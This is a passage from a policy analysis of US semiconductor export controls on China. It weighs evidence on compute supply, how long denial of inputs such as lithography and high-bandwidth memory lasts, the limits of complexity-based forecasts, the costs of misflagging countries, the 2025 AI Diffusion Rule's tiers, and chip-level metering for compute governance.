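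The result is very different if foreign supply is growing too. If the country's imports would grow by 50 percent a year in either case, it would have less compute than without the controls for about 40 years, even if its own output grew by 60 percent a year. Domestic production can make up for the lost imports only if it grows faster than they would have. Worldwide sales of AI compute are still growing very fast, and Huawei may fall further behind Nvidia if it can't get foreign memory. On this evidence, the controls will probably reduce China's supply of compute for at least the next few years, even if they also speed up the growth of its chip industry.

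That conclusion applies to compute, not to the ability to make chips. Because of the controls, a Chinese company could learn to make advanced processors years sooner, even if China had less compute than it would otherwise have bought. Whether the controls sped up that learning matters more for the spread of capability, but there is much less evidence about it.

### A China without controls

To tell whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking, we would need to know what China would have done without them. Its government aimed, in its industrial plan *Made in China 2025*, for domestic producers to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by 2025. Its national chip fund had put in about $20 billion before starting a second phase of $28 billion in 2019. Some of Huawei's and SMIC's progress since 2022 would therefore have happened anyway.

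If American restrictions were the main reason for China's effort to replace foreign chips, the recent relaxation of the controls to allow H200 sales should have weakened that effort. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found in February that the looser policy did not appear to be changing China's plans. China may have been set on self-sufficiency regardless of the controls. Or the earlier controls may have already convinced Chinese officials that they couldn't depend on American suppliers, and one change of policy was not enough to reassure them. A few weeks of evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

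China has also restricted American chips. It barred Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023, and Micron later decided to stop supplying server chips there, as ITIF notes. A fall in American sales therefore does not always result from American rules. Those rules have also changed over time. After Washington stopped enforcing the January 2025 rule, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne. Comparing China before and after October 2022 would measure the combined effect of strict rules, exemptions and weak enforcement, during a worldwide boom in demand for AI.

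A density forecast from before the October 2022 export controls would be of little use for estimating how China's chipmaking would have developed without them. China already specialised in nearly every technological field by then, so density would have given almost the same score to mature chips, which China now makes in huge numbers, and to leading AI processors, which it still lacks the machines to make.

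## What would such forecasts imply for export controls?

A forecast that gives mature chips and leading AI processors the same score can't be used to estimate how long a ban on either would remain effective. Complexity methods might still help with narrower questions, such as which inputs to deny, which states to restrict and which third countries could become rival suppliers.

### How long would a denial last?

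A country that can't buy an input can learn to make it, find another seller or smuggle it. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, uses the term "adaptive resilience" for a target country's ability to cope, and bases it on the country's own capabilities and alternative partners.

American policy has relied on a simpler measure, market share. Its central assumption, according to Dallas (2024), is that dominating a specialised area by this measure creates a "chokepoint". But market share shows only who sells an input now. A company could have 90 percent of the market for a plastic chip tray that any moulding firm could copy within months.

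Complexity theory suggests a better test. An input should be slow to replace if the knowledge behind it is tacit, few companies have that knowledge, and the target country makes few similar products, but quick to replace if many companies make it and it is closely related to the country's existing industries. The table applies this test to China, and the times in the last column are rough judgements.

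| Input | Tacit knowledge | Makers | Distance from China's industries | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Very high | One company | Far | A decade or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | High | Three main companies | Fairly near | Several years |
| Ordinary chip assembly | Modest | Many, in many countries | None | Already replaced |

Lithography fits the theory well. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first extreme-ultraviolet prototype, in 2001, to machines that made commercial chips. China may be quicker because it can hire people who have worked on the technology and knows it can be done, but volume production before the 2030s looks unlikely.

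The theory fits export controls better than the formula does. Suppose a customs code covered only ASML's machines, and the Netherlands was the only exporter. The formula would then set the machines' proximity to another Dutch speciality $j$ at $1/k_j$, where $k_j$ is the number of countries that specialise in $j$. If five countries specialise in flower bulbs and 30 in precision motors, the machines would be six times as close to flower bulbs as to motors. Density is therefore least informative about goods with a single maker, which are often the goods a government most wants to control. For those goods, engineers would have to judge how close a country is to being able to make them.

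High-bandwidth memory is a stack of ordinary memory chips joined by vertical connections. China already makes ordinary memory in volume, so it has fewer capabilities left to develop than it does for lithography, although making tall stacks with few defects takes practice. If Chinese companies still can't produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity in the early 2030s, the relatedness test's prediction for this technology will have been wrong.

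A ban on ordinary assembly would achieve nothing, because China already has a large assembly industry. Advanced packaging, which joins an AI processor to its memory, is much scarcer, so a ban on it could have an effect. An analyst who classed both as "assembly" would get the wrong answer for one of them.

Older controls mostly fit the test. The United States once restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition, but little of the knowledge was tacit. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how it spread through academic papers and open-source software, and Washington had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Jet engines depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and China needed more than 30 years to develop its own for fighters. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) argues that American semiconductor controls will outlast China's controls on rare earths. The test would predict the same if processing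 minerals is easier to learn than making advanced chips. But these are well-known cases with mostly known outcomes, so they can't show how often the test would be right in advance.

In 2007 the United States began to require licences for certain goods when an exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported similar goods which officials had dropped from the draft list. Through 2013, affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent relative to the comparison firms. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55 percent, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap.

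After October 2022, by contrast, several other countries increased their exports of chipmaking equipment to China. One possible reason for the difference is that officials in 2007 had checked whether other countries sold each product, though they gave more weight to its military use and the size of American exports. How long export controls keep a product from the target country can therefore depend as much on third countries as on the target.

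How useful a delay is also depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that chip controls could give the United States a strategic advantage if transformative AI arrives within two or three years, but would backfire if it takes a decade or more and China becomes self-sufficient first. On that reasoning, a few years' delay in memory could be useful in the first case but of little use in the second.

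### When a control changes the forecast

A forecaster who trains a model on decades of fairly open trade assumes that the same patterns will continue. Export controls change both the trade data and companies' reasons for entering an industry.

Export controls can change a country's RCA even if its own exports stay the same. Suppose chips make up $100 billion of $20 trillion in world exports, and a country exports $0.9 billion of chips out of $200 billion in total, giving it an RCA of 0.9. If a control eliminates $20 billion of other countries' chip sales, the country's RCA rises to 1.1, above the threshold of 1 at which it counts as specialised in chips. Rerouted shipments can also raise the RCA of a port or an assembly centre.

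Goods trade may also understate how much contact a country has lost. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, an economics working paper, finds that technology flows between countries are far more sensitive to geopolitical distance than trade in goods is. A country could keep importing machines while losing the licences and advice that help its engineers learn to make them.

Controls also change how much effort firms put into innovation. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, affected firms raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Domestic suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their applications in related technologies, but only from roughly one a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. The researchers also had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax records, so some firms may have become suppliers because they had innovated.

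*Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the recent controls prompted a similar response, bringing together Chinese companies and institutes that had previously been less committed to replacing American technology. A density forecast made before the controls would have missed this extra effort.

More research doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. In *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) built a model in which American controls slow technological progress in both countries, because China receives much less foreign knowledge and the United States does less research. The evidence from 2007 is compatible with this, since Liu and colleagues compared affected firms with unaffected ones, which can't show whether China as a whole moved faster. They also counted patents, and a firm can patent many improvements without being able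 to make the product it has lost access to.

Jiho Yoon and colleagues modelled the choice of how strict export controls should be as a game between the controlling country and its rival. According to Ansari's summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), controls in their model that are too strict speed up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones let the rival evade them.

A simpler invented example shows how a stricter control can deny its target less of an input. Suppose a total ban would cost the target $10 billion a year for ten years, and the target could spend $30 billion on a programme that produces a substitute after four years. Under the ban, the programme would save $60 billion over the last six years, so the target invests and loses only four years' worth of supply. A control that blocks 45 percent of supply would cost the target $4.5 billion a year, so the programme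 would save only $27 billion. The target doesn't invest, and over the decade it loses 4.5 years' worth of supply.

The result reverses if the substitute takes nine years. The programme would then save at most $10 billion, so the target wouldn't invest, and a total ban would deny it the full ten years' worth. This example favours strict controls on inputs that are slow to replace, such as lithography machines, and more caution about restricting those that the target could soon make.

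However, the example assumes that the target compares only costs and savings. China was paying for a domestic chip industry before 2022 and did not appear to slow down when Washington relaxed its rules. If a target will build the substitute anyway, a milder control gives it more supply in the meantime. Expectations also matter, because a target that expects a ban next year may start its programme now. *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2025) shows that a government can have reason to influence foreign innovation, and that commitments about policy matter because foreign innovators look ahead.

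Strict controls also encourage smuggling. *The economics of compute export controls* points out that the incentive to get round a barrier grows with the price gap it creates. Early reactions can overstate how decisive a control is. For example, *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) collects commentary claiming that the American restrictions had "hobbled" China's chip industry.

A useful forecast would therefore give at least two probabilities, one with the control and one without it. Past trade provides many examples of countries entering industries under open trade but few under strict controls, so the probability with the control would rest mostly on judgement. Acting on forecasts also makes them harder to score. If a government restricts every country that a model flags and none of them succeeds, nobody can tell whether the controls worked or the model was wrong.

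### What the errors cost

Suppose that, without controls, 5 of 150 countries would learn to build frontier AI in the next decade, and that a model flags 20 countries, including 4 of those 5.

| | Will succeed | Won't succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 129 | 130 |
| Total | 5 | 145 | 150 |

The model's precision is 20 percent and its recall is 80 percent. A government that restricted all 20 flagged states would restrict 16 needlessly.

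That would be an excellent model by the standards of this field. A model with the error rates of the boosted trees in *Product Progression* would flag about three of the same 150 states, and it would have roughly a two in three chance of missing all five that later succeed.

Whether the invented model is good enough depends on what a restriction costs and achieves. Restricting a flagged state is worthwhile on average if

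$$P \times e \times B > C$$

where $P$ is the model's precision, $e$ is the chance that the control delays a state that would otherwise succeed, $B$ is the benefit of that delay, and $C$ is the cost of restricting one state. With $P$ at 20 percent and $e$ at 50 percent, $B$ has to be more than ten times $C$. If restricting a state costs $2 billion, a delay has to be worth more than $20 billion.

A government could also widen the list to catch the fifth state. Suppose that required flagging 60 states. Only one of the 40 additional restrictions would be correctly targeted, a precision of 2.5 percent, so the benefit of a delay would have to be more than 80 times the cost of a restriction. The wider list might still be worthwhile if the fifth state would sell chips to the other four, because a single missed supplier can undo several restrictions.

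Restrictions can do harm beyond lost sales. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that American controls led to a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains. Needless restrictions may also push states towards other suppliers. According to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 to pursue AI sovereignty, defined as complete independence from foreign technology platforms. Most of those countries won't build frontier models, but they could buy Chinese chips and so help fund better ones. If restrictions provoked even two of the 16 wrongly flagged states into building frontier AI, the policy would have created two new developers while trying to delay four.

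The same list would be much more useful for choosing which countries analysts should study in detail. Studying 20 states takes few resources, and the 16 false alarms would waste some of the analysts' time but wouldn't end any sales or alliances.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set different limits for different groups of countries. The worldwide licensing rule covered advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. The United States issued it in January 2025 and abandoned it that May, before exporters had to comply with most of it.

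The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* counts 19 low-risk destinations, including the United States, and 25 embargoed ones, with every other country in between.

| Tier | Examples | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, France | Generally no licence, if the buyer certified compliance |
| Middle | Switzerland, Singapore, India, Israel, Poland | Limited quantities, with larger ones for approved data centres |
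| Embargoed | China, Russia, Iran, Haiti, Somalia | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

To qualify for the low-risk tier, a country needed government measures against diverting technology to others and an "ecosystem" that would enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security interests of the United States and its allies. The embargoed tier came from an existing list of countries under American arms embargoes, plus Macau.

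The bureau used these criteria to judge whom it could trust with the chips, not to forecast which countries would build frontier AI. If it had restricted the countries most likely to build it, Japan, South Korea and France would have faced tighter limits than Haiti and Somalia. Capability may even have counted in a country's favour, since an ecosystem that uses advanced AI needs skilled people and companies.

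The terms for the middle tier also suggest that the bureau did not rely on forecasts for each country. Through 2027, each country's basic allocation was a total processing performance of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, regardless of its size or industries. The bureau could double the allocation if a government gave security assurances. Country forecasts would probably have led to different allocations for India and Iceland. Fifty thousand H100s would have been ample for a model like South Korea's A.X K1, and the bureau wrote that companies in these countries could still develop any model short of the frontier.

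The rule contained a forecast about the size of computing clusters. It allowed each approved data-centre company to install the equivalent of up to 40,000 H100s in a middle-tier country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The limit for the end of 2026 was about 270,000 H100s, so the bureau evidently expected frontier training to need a cluster of roughly that size by the end of 2025. Anyone can check that figure against the clusters companies have built, but the country tiers contained no testable prediction.

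Critics thought the rule was too broad. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports that they feared it would weaken American companies and leave gaps for competitors to fill, and says the bureau seemed to have accepted this criticism. Since the limits never took full effect, there is no evidence on whether middle-tier countries would have turned to Chinese suppliers or met the conditions for more American chips.

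### States, inputs or uses

Complexity scores are least useful for choosing which states to restrict. They do cover almost every country, use public data and are harder for lobbyists to influence than an official's judgement, and they might identify a state that nobody had considered. But they ignore size and money, which have mattered most for frontier models so far, and they don't distinguish friendly states from hostile ones. A government would get a better shortlist by asking which states can pay for a frontier developer, though it would still have to decide which of them it distrusts.

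The scores could help more with choosing which inputs to control. FDD (2025), a think tank that favours strict controls, wants them to focus on chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and model know-how. CSIS's *Optimizing Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies* starts by comparing existing control lists to see where they overlap. Neither approach shows who could supply an input in five years. In 2007, officials asked whether other countries already sold each product, and relatedness scores could help them identify countries that might soon learn to make it. If several friendly states have the related industries, the controlling country should get their agreement before it acts.

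The main objection is that customs codes are broader than the controls. The 2007 draft covered 26 types of physical goods, which corresponded to 77 customs categories, some of which included goods that the rule did not control. Companies can also redesign products to stay just within a limit. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* describes how Nvidia did this for its Chinese customers. The permitted and forbidden chips could share a customs code. Customs codes also do not cover know-how.

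The 2007 rule also offers a way to test the idea. Using only data up to 2006, an analyst could calculate each country's density for the 59 controlled categories and the 18 that officials dropped. The analyst could then check whether density predicted which countries began exporting them by 2013 better than past RCA did. If it did not, officials could look for countries that already export a little of each product instead.

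Complexity scores add little to controls on uses, such as a ban on sales for military purposes, because these controls depend on what a buyer does with a product, not on what its country can make. The scores might still help identify suspicious imports. If a country with few data centres or electronics factories suddenly imports billions of dollars' worth of servers, somebody may be sending them elsewhere. But a new data centre would look the same in the trade data, so inspectors would still have to check.

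Use-based controls can also restrict more trade than regulators intend. The 2007 rule applied to military uses, but Liu and colleagues report that many American exporters couldn't work out Chinese firms' ties to the military and avoided any sale that might be risky. Newer rules require more evidence. Under the January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, an exporter must certify, among other things, that the recipient has adequate security procedures and that an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips (Federal Register, 2026).

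Checking what happens inside a data centre is harder. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperated. If they are right 95 percent of the time for both training and other jobs, and one job in 100 is training, only about 16 percent of the jobs they flag would be training. Meters built into the chips could provide better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely.

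Governments can require such meters only while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all of the leading chips. Ansari estimates that this period will end between 2032 and 2036. That estimate is itself a forecast of how capabilities will spread, and an error of a few years could determine whether the meters arrive in time.
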